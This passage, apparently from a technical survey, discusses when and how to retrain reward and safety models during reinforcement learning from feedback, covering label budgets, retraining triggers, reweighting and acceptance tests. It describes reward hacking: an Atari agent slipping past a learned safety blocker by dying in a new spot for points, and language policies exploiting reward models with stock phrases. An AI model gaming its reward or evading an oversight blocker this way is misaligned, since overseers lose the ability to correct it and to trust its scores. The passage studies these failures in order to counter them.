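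The formula fails if the developer labels only the replies with the most disagreement, because πᵢ is then zero for all the others and weighting can't make up for their missing labels. Part of every labelling round should therefore go to random replies, even when selection works well. With very few random labels, however, the estimate is noisy. If the 100 labels in the second group had contained four mistakes instead of two, the estimate would have been 6.6%.

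Labeling randomly chosen replies also shows whether the selection rule is worth its share of the budget. If the scoring model is wrong about as often on random low-disagreement replies as on high-disagreement ones, ranking by disagreement doesn't help find mistakes. The correlations Gleave and Irving measured suggest this could easily happen.

Random sampling of current behaviour still misses whatever the policy has learned to avoid. Chirra and colleagues explain that when the safety model rates some states as safer than they are, the policy visits them, and the evaluator's labels correct the error. But the policy avoids states that the model rates as more dangerous than they are, so those errors never get corrected. When the researchers kept only the labels from roughly the last two rounds of data collection, the policy became too cautious, and they suggest that these uncorrected errors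 were part of the reason.

Keeping old labels helps, because earlier policies visited some of those states. ReQueST's search for low predicted reward could also help, since it shows people behaviour that the model rates as unsafe and lets them mark it as harmless. A chatbot developer could do the same by asking annotators to label a random sample of the replies that the safety model scored as most dangerous, including replies from an earlier version of the policy.

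## Comparing the labelling cost with a fixed schedule

The alternative to a trigger is a fixed schedule, in which the developer buys a set number of labels at set intervals whether or not the scoring model needs them. A trigger saves labels by skipping rounds, but it also adds some labelling of its own:

total labels = calibration labels + (alarms × labels per alarm) + audit labels.

Calibration labels show how disagreement relates to accuracy, so the developer can set the threshold without guessing. Audit labels, collected on a random sample of current behaviour, measure the scoring model's error even when the trigger hasn't fired. Both plans need the same labels for the first version of the model, so those labels don't affect the comparison.

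In an example with invented numbers, a fixed schedule of 20 rounds with 500 labels each needs 10,000 labels. Suppose a trigger raises six alarms in the same run, and the developer collects 500 labels after each alarm, plus 500 for calibration and 1,000 for audits. The total is 6 × 500 + 500 + 1,000 = 4,500 labels, a saving of 55%. Each further alarm adds 500 labels, so at 17 alarms the total reaches 10,000, the same as the fixed schedule.

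False alarms could easily use up that margin. The two-sigma control limit described earlier causes about 11 false alarms in 500 batches, which brings the total to about 17 when added to six real ones.

Nine scheduled rounds of 500 labels would also need only 4,500 labels. The trigger is therefore worth using only if its six rounds are better timed than nine evenly spaced ones. Comparing it with the original 20 rounds doesn't test this. A fair test would give both plans the same number of labels and compare the resulting policies.

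### Fixed schedules in simulated robotics

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared schedules in this way, although none of the schedules reacted to the policy. B-Pref is a set of simulated tasks for testing reinforcement learning from preferences, such as walking on four legs or pressing a button with a robot arm. A program that knows the true reward answers the preference questions. In a typical setting for the walking tasks, it answers 200 questions per session, up to a total of 2,000.

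The experiment compared three schedules with the same total number of questions. One had the same number in every session. Another started with twice as many as the constant schedule and decreased over time, much like the schedule Ibarz and colleagues used for Atari. The third started with half as many and increased over time. In most tasks, neither changing schedule did much better than the constant one over ten runs per task.

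The choice of questions mattered more. On the four-legged task, selecting questions by ensemble disagreement or entropy beat selecting them at random. If doubling or halving the early labels makes little difference, the better timing from a trigger may not help much either, at least on tasks like these. But a trigger can change the timing of labels much more than that, and Lee and colleagues leave adaptive schedules to future work.

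Some evidence, however, favours changing the frequency of feedback during training. In *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) trained simulated robot arms to reach a target. A simulated teacher sometimes told the arm that its last movement had taken it further away, and the arm then undid the movement and tried another. The researchers varied how often the teacher stepped in, from never to 99% of the time. The best frequency changed during training and with the difficulty of the task, so they recommend adjusting it as the policy improves. Their feedback guided exploration and didn't train a reward model, so the result may not apply to labelling data for one.

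### Fixed schedules for language models

Research papers usually treat a fixed schedule as part of the method. For example, *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) defines iterative training as a set number of rounds, each with new human comparisons and no option to skip them.

Two early commercial systems worked similarly. Anthropic reported in 2022 that it updated its assistant's reward model and policy about once a week with new human comparisons, and Meta reported in 2023 that it collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches. Laboratories have disclosed little about their current practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production training as a process in which developers keep updating preference data, safety policies and reward models. Changes to safety policies are a reason to keep some scheduled labelling, because ensemble disagreement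 can't detect them.

The most detailed recent account is *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers a chat model in commercial use. Its developers add each new batch of human preferences to the training data and retrain the reward model. Each retraining improved accuracy on the newest batch but did little for older ones, which suggests that every batch contained preference patterns the model hadn't learned. The developers had kept the annotation guidelines nearly constant, so most of the difference between batches was probably due to input shift. The accuracy figures don't show whether the policy would have suffered if the developers had skipped a batch.

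In 2025 and 2026, no laboratory appears to have published a rule for buying labels when a statistic crosses a limit, though some may use one privately. Outsiders often can't work out what the existing schedules cost. For example, *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, doesn't give a figure for how much human preference data was used for the Qwen models.

A scheduled round can also produce labels that are little help with the current problem. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) repeatedly retrained a reward model after the policy had picked up a bias that the preference data rewarded. Each round added GPT-4.1's rankings of four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts. By then nearly all the policy's responses had the bias, so most new comparisons were between two biased responses and couldn't show whether the bias was good or bad. Later rounds weakened the bias because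 the new comparisons diluted the older ones that rewarded it, but the policy's win rate also improved less.

### Four hours of watching Atari

The most extreme fixed schedule collects every label at the start. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this with a person who watched an Atari agent and stopped it from doing anything catastrophic. Two of the researchers took the role of overseer. The procedure was:

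1. For about four and a half hours, the overseer watches every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent is about to cause a catastrophe, the overseer substitutes a safe action and the agent receives a penalty.
2. The game pauses while a neural network, the blocker, learns to imitate the overseer's decisions. The researchers set its threshold low enough to miss as few catastrophes as possible, at the price of some unnecessary blocking.
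3. The blocker takes over, and the agent trains at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The blocker is a safety model that can intervene. Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined three: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. In Pong and Space Invaders the agents learned to play well without any catastrophes. In Road Runner the blocker reduced deaths by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but didn't eliminate them.

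An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker had failed. Agents in this game can earn more points by dying at the right moment, because they then repeat part of the easy first level. The blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight.

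That position looked unlike the rest of the game, which is presumably why the blocker didn't recognise the danger, but labelling mistakes also contributed. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the blocker, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. If a trigger had responded to this failure by buying 500 new labels, that might have helped less than spending 20 minutes checking the old ones.

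Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time per observation, N is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs to learn from, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. The small ρ is what made this affordable, because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes all the time. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to about 100,000. With that ratio from the start, labelling would have taken 110 days.

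Harder games can require more labelling time. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. The researchers estimate that watching all those frames would take at least a year. At Pong's rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years without a break.

The same ratio affects the audit labels in the cost formula. If one reply in 100,000 is dangerous, a random audit of 1,000 replies has a 99% chance of containing none. A developer can therefore use 1,000 audit labels to measure the rate of common mistakes, but has to search deliberately for rare, dangerous replies.

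Reusing a safety model spreads the labelling work over several runs. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents with other designs, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This is a better result than that of the frozen Atari reward models of Ibarz and colleagues, which new agents learned to exploit, but the forbidden zone in Pong is a very simple safety rule.

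Saunders and colleagues suggest calling the overseer back as the agent's behaviour shifts, or only when the agent approaches unfamiliar states. They add that a rule for deciding when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. This is much stricter than what a reward model needs, because a late alarm there usually means some wasted training. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) later used an ensemble of four blockers that check several imagined steps ahead. It uses the ensemble's predictions to block actions and keep exploration away from danger, but still relies on a period of human oversight for the labels.

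### Weighing staleness against retraining cost

A threshold on error or disagreement leaves out the cost of retraining. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) proposes a method that includes it, the Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA). CARA distinguishes the labelled data that arrive in each batch from the queries, which are the unlabelled cases the model has to make predictions for. In the paper's example, an estate agent's customers ask only about mansions. If the price of studio flats changes, the model is out of date, but retraining it would hardly help anyone.

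For one query q and a batch D of labelled cases, CARA estimates the cost of keeping the old model as

ψ(q) = (1/|D|) Σ sim(q, x) × ℓ(x, y), summed over the cases (x, y) in D.

Here ℓ is 1 if the model gets the labelled case wrong and 0 otherwise, and sim measures how similar the case is to the query. Suppose a batch has four labelled cases and the model is wrong about one. A query with similarity 0.9 to that case has a cost of 0.9/4 = 0.225, and one with similarity 0.1 has a cost of 0.025. CARA calculates the staleness cost by adding up the costs of all current queries and subtracting the same sum computed with the model's training data.

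The developer has to express the cost of retraining in the same unit. In one example from the paper, five seconds of training count as much as 150 misclassified queries. CARA has three versions, each with its own rule for when to retrain:

- when the current staleness cost reaches a threshold
- when the staleness cost added up since the last retraining reaches a threshold
- every so many batches

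Each version uses 25 batches of past data to find the settings with the lowest combined cost, then applies them to new batches.

The table gives results on three real datasets, averaged over a range of retraining costs. Each cell shows the number of retrainings and the accuracy on queries.

| Dataset | CARA, threshold | CARA, periodic | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.4; 68% | 7.8; 70% | 20.0; 72% |
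| Flight delays | 27.7; 60% | 24.4; 60% | 24.0; 62% |
| Forest cover | 16.6; 66% | 17.1; 67% | 43.2; 80% |

On these averages, the drift detector ADWIN was more accurate than CARA on all three datasets, contrary to the abstract's claim that CARA is more accurate than drift detectors. CARA was more accurate when the retraining cost was low and, as intended, made more errors when it was high. Its advantage is a lower combined cost, which with the threshold rule was 6% to 26% above the best possible in hindsight, compared with 74% to 286% for ADWIN.

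The threshold rule's advantage over periodic retraining is less consistent. The rule had a much lower combined cost on electricity prices and a somewhat lower one on forest cover, but a slightly higher one on flight delays. A fixed schedule wastes effort when most changes in the data don't affect the queries the model receives. In an artificial dataset where the data kept changing but the queries stayed in one place, the cost of periodic retraining was 105% higher than that of the best possible plan, while the threshold rule's was 16% higher.

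CARA does not save labels, because it assumes that every batch arrives labelled and decides only whether to retrain on it. It can also miss a shift that matters in reinforcement learning. If the queries move to a region where the model was always poor, but the labelled data stay the same, the staleness cost is zero. That makes sense in CARA's setting, since training on the same data would give the same model. But a reward model's queries are the policy's responses, and new labels could help when those responses shift. To use CARA, a developer would have to give it audit labels from the current policy in every batch.

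### A large test of triggers against periodic retraining

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared periodic retraining with two triggers in 3,933 runs on data streams. One trigger fired when the error rate over the last 200 predictions exceeded a fixed threshold, and the other fired when ADWIN, a drift detector, detected a change in the errors. Each rule could retrain the model at most 5, 10 or 20 times. Retraining took time, and until it finished, the old model stayed in use and no other retraining could start.

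The artificial streams had 10,000 cases, and the correct labels began to change halfway through. The change was a single permanent switch, a gradual shift over 1,000 cases, or a switch back and forth every 1,000 cases. The table shows accuracy after the change began, for a model frozen between retrainings.

| Change in the correct labels | Periodic | Error threshold | ADWIN | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
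| Abrupt | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Back and forth | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

Periodic retraining clearly did better than the triggers under abrupt and gradual change. The triggers did better when the labels changed back and forth, but the difference could be due to chance. Periodic retraining also had the highest average accuracy on two real datasets, one on network intrusions and one on loan defaults, though Dasari could build only three versions of each stream.

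The triggers failed for opposite reasons. When retraining was quick, the error threshold used its whole budget before the labels changed. ADWIN triggered too rarely, and under gradual change it used only 30% of its budget.

The error threshold's failure reflects its low setting more than a weakness of triggers in general. Dasari set it at 27%, when the normal error rate was 23.8%. An error rate measured on 200 predictions has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points from sampling alone, so the threshold was only about one standard deviation above normal. A limit three standard deviations above normal would have been near 33%. Slow retraining happened to reduce the problem, because the rule couldn't trigger another retraining while one was under way. Under abrupt change, the rule's accuracy rose from 49.3% with quick retraining to 71.7% with slow retraining, slightly above the periodic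 average in the table.

Delays can also hurt a fixed schedule. With 20 retrainings planned at intervals of 500 cases and a delay of 520 cases, every second retraining had to be skipped, which halved the budget. Similarly, a developer whose annotators take a week to answer gains nothing by scheduling a round every five days.

When the model also learned from every labelled case as it arrived, the choice of rule hardly mattered, and all three rules finished within about 1.3 percentage points of never retraining. Asghari and colleagues' method for language models similarly updates the reward model after every batch of prompts, but it needs a steady supply of labels.

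Dasari's study has serious limits as a guide to reward models. It uses a simple linear classifier, correct labels arrive right after each prediction, and the budget restricts retraining but not labelling. Both triggers monitor errors, which a developer can't measure without labels, and neither uses ensemble disagreement. The simulated changes are also standard shifts, while the main problem in reinforcement learning is input shift.

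### No direct comparison inside reinforcement learning

No published study appears to compare a variance trigger with a fixed schedule during reinforcement learning when both use the same number of labels. The claim that such triggers save labels without harming the policy is therefore untested.

Some theoretical work comes close to this comparison. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) describes algorithms that ask for a preference between two trajectories only when the predictions of randomly drawn reward models differ enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) also skips pairs whose outcome is nearly certain, and proves that the number of labels is at most on the order of d²/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features that describe a response and Δ is the gap in reward between the best response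 and the next best. This bound doesn't grow in proportion to the length of training, whereas the number of labels under a fixed schedule does. However, both methods decide pair by pair whether to request a label, so they combine the choice of when to label with the choice of what to label. Also, a guarantee proved for a simple model of rewards may not hold for an ensemble of neural networks that share the same mistakes.

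None of the experiments described earlier makes the full comparison. RLSF used novelty instead of variance and changed both the selection of cases and the timing. Winter and colleagues isolated the timing, but on data streams without a policy. SPARQ doesn't retrain a reward model.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would train the same policy several times, varying only when they retrain the reward and safety models. Each run would use the same number of labels, including those for calibration and audits, and the same method of selecting cases. People who hadn't supplied any of the training labels would then judge the final policies.

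### When to use a trigger

No one has run that experiment yet, but a trigger is most likely to beat periodic retraining when the scoring model stays accurate for long stretches and then fails suddenly, as in the *Cooper* run. The developer also needs a statistic that tracks error in this task, a low rate of false alarms, and annotators who can start quickly. Long runs favour a trigger too, because the calibration labels only have to be collected once.

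A fixed schedule is the better choice when the policy changes steadily, because there is something new to label in every round. It is also safer when the developer has no earlier run to use for setting the threshold, or when people's standards change from time to time. If annotators work in weekly shifts, an alarm partway through the week may not reduce the labelling cost.

Reinforcement learning often involves both steady change and sudden exploits, which is a reason to combine a fixed schedule with a trigger. Dasari suggests a low-frequency schedule with extra rounds after alarms, though the study didn't test it. In the invented example, the developer could label 250 random replies in each of ten scheduled rounds, and these 2,500 labels would also serve as audit labels. Adding 500 calibration labels and 500 labels for each of six alarms brings the total to 6,000. The combined plan needs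 fewer labels than the original schedule as long as there are no more than 13 alarms. It needs 1,500 more labels than the trigger alone, but the developer gets new labels ten times during the run even if the trigger never fires.

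## Retraining the model and testing the new version

After an alarm, the developer has three options. They can retrain the scoring model on the old labels with different weights, which takes only computation. They can buy new labels, chosen by one of the selection rules above, and retrain on those as well. Or they can leave the model's parameters unchanged and correct its output, for example by subtracting a penalty for a trick the policy has just learned. Reweighting can help only with input shift, because under standard shift some of the old labels are wrong.

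### Reweighting the old labels

Suppose annotators compared pairs of summaries written by the starting policy π₁, and training has since produced the policy πᵢ. The current policy would still write some of those summaries and would almost never write others. Off-policy corrected reward modelling, the method of Ackermann and colleagues, gives the first kind more weight. For a prompt x with preferred response A and rejected response B, the weight is

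w = πᵢ(A|x) πᵢ(B|x) / (π₁(A|x) π₁(B|x)),

and the reward model minimises the average of

−w log σ(r(A) − r(B)).

If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write A and a fifth as likely to write B, the pair's weight is w = 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Dividing by π₁ cancels the old policy's probability of producing the pair, so the weighted loss on old pairs equals, on average, the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy. With enough labels on old pairs, the reward model's parameters approach θ*, the best parameters for the current policy, without any labels on that policy's responses.

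The weights change with every policy update, so in theory the reward model needs retraining each time. That would take far too much computation, and Ackermann and colleagues retrain after every k updates instead:

1. Train the reward model on the labelled comparisons. All weights equal 1, because the policy hasn't changed yet.
2. Train the policy for k updates, with a KL penalty for moving away from the policy at the start of this stage.
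3. Compute the weights under the current policy and retrain the reward model.
4. Return to step 2.

In the main experiments, each stage lasted 100,000 generated responses. The table shows how often the final policy's responses beat the reference responses, according to the larger reward model that replaced human judges.

| Task and policy | Fixed reward model | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
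| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs. The method won in every row, but the gains on the chatbot task are small.

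The weights may explain little of this gain, because they were almost equal in the language-model experiments. Raw weights vary enormously because the per-token ratios are multiplied together. If two responses have 100 tokens each and the current policy makes each token 5% more likely, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. To keep such pairs from dominating the loss, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001. This turns 17,000 into 1.01, so the reward model was retrained on nearly the same loss as before.

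In the single runs described earlier, the full two-stage method reached a win rate of 68.6%, barely above the 67.5% from moving the KL penalty's anchor alone. Stronger weights didn't clearly help either. When the weights were raised to powers from 0.001 to 0.03, win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no trend, compared with 64.4% for a fixed reward model. Part of the benefit may come from replacing the reward model with one that makes slightly different mistakes, which the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit. The best evidence that the weights themselves help comes from the toy task with two-dimensional actions, where the researchers used raw weights and the retrained model became more accurate near the current policy.

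The formula also needs the original policy's probability for every labelled response. A developer who sampled the responses can save this probability with each one, or keep a copy of the original policy and compute it later. Responses written by people or by another company's model usually have no recorded probability. An earlier method, Weighted Preference Optimization, uses only the current policy's probability as the weight. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is correct only if the original policy was equally likely to write every response, a condition that no useful policy meets.

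### Effective sample size

Uneven weights reduce the amount of information in a set of labels. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted comparisons would be as informative:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

With 100 equal weights, the ESS is 100. If the policy has changed so much that 99 comparisons have a weight of 0.1 and one has a weight of 90.1, the weights still add up to 100, so the numerator is 10,000. The squared weights add up to 99 × 0.01 + 90.1² = 8,119, and the ESS is 10,000/8,119, or about 1.2. The developer then needs new labels, because the retrained model would depend almost entirely on one annotator's choice between two responses.

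Flattening the weights raises the ESS but weakens the correction. In the example, taking the square root of each weight raises the ESS to about 17. Raising each weight to the power 0.001 brings the ESS to almost exactly 100, but the loss then hardly differs from the unweighted one. The developer should therefore compute the ESS from the raw weights. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound for the retrained model also supports this, because it grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. Doubling that weight requires roughly four times as many labels for the same guarantee.

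The old labels can be insufficient even when the ESS is high. If all 100 weights were 0.001, the ESS would still be 100, even though the current policy would almost never write any of the labelled responses. The average weight should therefore be checked too. It should be close to 1, and an average far below 1 means that the labelled sample misses most of what the policy now writes.

Neither number has a standard cut-off, but the learning curve of the first reward model is a reasonable guide. If that model needed 5,000 comparisons to become accurate enough, an ESS of 800 is probably too low.

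### Combining old and new labels

A team that collects new labels also has to decide what to do with the old labels, the earlier reward models, and a policy that has already trained on bad scores. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested several options for each.

The researchers trained a small, 410-million-parameter language model over four rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences in place of people. They then trained a new reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs, and used it to train the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every combination with eight random seeds.

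| Decision | Options | Most reliable option |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | All rounds, latest round, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds |
| Reward models | Latest model, average score, lowest score, or averaged parameters | Little difference with small models |
| Starting policy | Original policy, latest policy, or a mixture | Original policy |

Pooling all preferences gave the highest true scores, especially when the policy had moved a moderate distance from its starting point. This is unsurprising, since by the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as the others. But every option had required collecting the same number of labels by then, so discarding some saved only computation. Chirra and colleagues' safety models also did worse when trained only on recent labels. Keeping all the labels works better except under standard shift.

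Combining reward models from different rounds didn't improve much on using the latest one. But with reward models of 160 million parameters, using the average or lowest of their scores performed nearly as well as pooling the preferences by the fourth round. Both require every old reward model to score each response, while averaging the models' parameters leaves only one model to run.

The choice of starting policy had the most lasting consequences. When training continued from the latest policy, early overoptimisation was hard to undo, and the average true score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. By then the policy's responses had become so uniform that further training had little to work with. The mixture started each round at

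(1 − η) × previous starting policy + η × previous trained policy,

computed on the parameters. It improved from round to round, but it couldn't rescue the runs with severe overoptimisation. Restarting from the original policy avoided the problem, at the cost of repeating the training.

Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds but didn't disappear. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at the same distance for every method of combining preferences, provided each round restarted from the original policy. Most methods gained little after the third round.

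Ackermann and colleagues continued from the latest policy and got better results, which seems to contradict this. The strength of the KL penalty may explain the difference. Ackermann and colleagues multiplied it by 0.05 and Wolf and colleagues by 0.0001, so Wolf and colleagues' policies were much freer to move into regions where the reward model was wrong. The reward scales differed, however, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. If labels on current behaviour show that quality hasn't fallen yet, continuing is probably safe. If it has fallen, the developer should go back to the original policy, or perhaps to a copy saved before the decline, although neither group reports testing a saved copy.

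### Updating the reward model from the policy's hidden states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step without buying labels. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that a language model computes as it processes each token. The researchers found that responses with similar hidden states tended to receive similar rewards, so hidden states carry information about quality.

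R2M adds a small module that combines the hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the response. After each policy update, it trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring response to each prompt over the lowest-scoring one. Only the new module and the final scoring layer change, which keeps the extra computation small. Because scores tend to bunch together late in training, a second term in the loss favours groups of responses in which one stands out from the rest.

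R2M raised the win rate of an eight-billion-parameter policy from 30.2% to 38.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses. It raised the win rate on a summarisation task from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on a separate set of preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

These gains are surprising, because the reward model supplies its own training labels. If the highest-scoring response is an exploit, the update strengthens the model's preference for it. This danger showed in one comparison, where retraining the scoring layer without the hidden states, on pairs the model had labelled itself, lowered the win rate on summaries to 66.9%, well below the result with no updates. The hidden states evidently helped, and replacing them with random noise removed the benefit. But the accuracy test used a fixed set of preferences instead of the trained policy's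 own responses, so it doesn't show whether the updated model detected that policy's exploits.

In R2M, the reward model's scores also depend on one policy's hidden states, so a developer who restarts from the original policy may have to adapt the module again.

### Correcting the score without retraining

If the scoring model is right about most behaviour and wrong about a few tricks, the developer can keep it and add a correction:

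corrected reward = original reward + g.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) learns a correction g to the original reward from annotators' preferences between the current policy's trajectories and those of a trusted reference policy. When the original reward ranks a pair correctly, the training loss keeps g close to zero. When it ranks a pair wrongly, the loss lowers the reward of the rejected trajectory and leaves the preferred trajectory's reward unchanged. This suits exploits because they are behaviours that the original reward scores too high.

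In tests on tasks known for exploits, the method needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. The rewards it repaired were hand-written, such as average speed in a traffic simulation. A learned reward model also has errors that nobody designed, possibly many more than a hand-written reward has, so the method might need to make a larger correction.

In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, published a method that writes its corrections in plain language. The reward for a response y to a prompt x is

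R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ Σ hⱼ(x, y),

where r is the reward model's score, hⱼ is 1 if the response shows the jth unwanted behaviour and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. The method, Dynalize, keeps the list of behaviours up to date as follows:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and looks for undesirable patterns in those that training is reinforcing.
2. If it finds a new pattern in responses to at least two prompts, it writes a description, which joins the list. It can add one at a time.
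3. A smaller language model checks every response against the whole list.
4. A behaviour leaves the list when none of the sampled responses shows it any more.

The researchers trained a counselling chatbot and a story-writing model for 200 steps each. When they trained with the reward model alone, about 60% of the chatbot's replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The reward model's score kept rising for both models, while scores on separate benchmarks rose and then fell.

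| Benchmark score | Reward model alone, peak | Reward model alone, end | With penalties, peak | With penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Penalties can reach the policy within a few training steps, while human labels may take days, so a developer could use penalties as a stopgap until the labels arrive. However, the penalties depend on a language model's judgement of what is undesirable, which no person checks. In the counselling experiment, GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and scored the benchmark, so its scores may have favoured the penalised policy. The decline without penalties looks real, since a different judge, Kimi K3, also recorded a fall, from 3.85 to 3.59.

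### Preparing the policy for new scores

Once a new scoring model is in use, other parts of the training system may still contain the old model's scores. The most obvious is the replay buffer, whose stored rewards the developer has to recompute. Ibarz and colleagues recomputed the rewards for each batch as the algorithm drew it. The developer can instead pause training after each update to the scoring model and recompute the whole buffer, so that no batch mixes the two versions' scores.

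Many algorithms also train a value function, a network that predicts how much reward the policy will collect from a given point onward. The policy learns from the difference between the reward it gets and this prediction. Suppose the old model gave a reward of 1 per step and the algorithm discounts future rewards by 1% per step. The predicted value is then 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the new model gives 0.5 for the same behaviour, the correct value is 50, but the network still predicts 100, so everything the policy does scores below the prediction. Recomputing the rewards in the buffer doesn't fix this immediately, because the network still has to learn the new values.

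Ackermann and colleagues reset the value function and the optimiser after each retraining. The optimiser keeps running averages of gradients produced by the old rewards. A new value function is inaccurate at first, and they suspect that this is why retraining every 25,000 or 50,000 responses worked less well than retraining every 100,000. A developer could keep the policy fixed briefly while the value function learns the new scores. Algorithms that compare several responses to the same prompt, such as GRPO and RLOO, don't need a value function, so they avoid this problem.

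The new scores may also have a different scale. Suppose the typical gap between two responses to the same prompt was 1 under the old model and is 4 under the new one. If the developer leaves the KL penalty unchanged, it becomes a quarter as strong relative to the reward, and the policy will move much further from its starting point. A fixed penalty such as Dynalize's 0.5 weakens in the same way. The developer can restore the original relative strength by measuring the gaps on a fixed set of responses and dividing the new scores by four. Measuring gaps within each prompt also cancels the arbitrary constants described earlier.

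Wolf and colleagues standardised scores before comparing reward models with the larger model that supplied the labels. They compared whole distributions because similar averages could hide differences among the highest scores. In every round, the difference between them grew again as the policy moved far from its starting point. So even after rescaling, a developer should check how the two versions rank the policy's best-scoring responses.

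If a safety model predicts probabilities, developers should check the new version's probabilities against labelled replies rather than rescale them. For both kinds of model, developers need to set a new baseline for the trigger, as described earlier.

### Fixed cases and critical classes

A retrained model can be better on average and worse at something important. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier That Teaches Itself*, describe an acceptance test for document classifiers that retrain automatically. A new version replaces the old one only if it passes two checks:

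- **Critical classes.** The developer lists the classes that matter most. The new version's F1 score must not fall on any of them.
- **Fixed cases.** The new version must not do worse on a set of labelled examples that never enters the training data.

For a safety model, the critical classes might be advice on self-harm and instructions for weapons. The fixed set should include every exploit that an earlier policy found, so that the developer will notice if a new version fails to catch one. If the developer changes the standard for judging cases, someone has to relabel the affected ones, or the test will reject models for following the new standard.

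The researchers tested the critical-class check on news articles, with business news as the critical class. Two properly trained candidates raised the F1 score from 0.609 to about 0.69, and both passed. A third candidate, trained with 60% of the business articles mislabelled, lowered the score to 0.345 and failed. This is an easy test, because almost any check would catch such a large drop. The researchers work for the company that sells the system, and they didn't test it on a policy that changes during training.

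The rule that no score may fall is too strict for small test sets. If the old and new versions are equally good but make different mistakes, the new one will score lower on a given class about half the time by chance. With five critical classes and independent results, it would pass all five only about 3% of the time. Developers can instead look at the cases where exactly one version is right. Suppose the new version gets 12 cases wrong that the old one got right, and gets 5 right that the old one got wrong. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this bad for the new version about 7% of the time, so developers have reason to label more cases of this kind before deciding.

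### Training a fresh policy on the new model

Passing fixed test cases is weak evidence that a policy can't exploit the new model. Baldo and colleagues showed this by retraining their counselling reward model on the exploits that Dynalize had found. They added about 15,000 pairs to roughly 30,000 original examples. Each new pair contained a high-scoring response that triggered no penalty and another that triggered at least one. Accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they then trained a policy on the new model alone, its benchmark score again rose and fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the exploits were new.

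Human labels on the same responses might have worked better, because the old reward model helped choose the preferred responses and could have passed its other biases into the new training data. But an acceptance test based on accuracy would have shown no difference between the two versions and no problem with either.

The remaining check is to freeze the new model, train a fresh policy on it, and have people judge the results. Reward learning studies usually report results only for the policy that was trained alongside the reward model. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) found that this can hide serious faults.

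Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They trained a policy and a reward model together, using preferences from a program that knew the true reward. They kept the number of comparisons the same but varied how long the policy trained between rounds of labelling, so that total training ranged from one million to eight million steps. For each setting they produced ten reward models, froze them, and trained five new policies on each.

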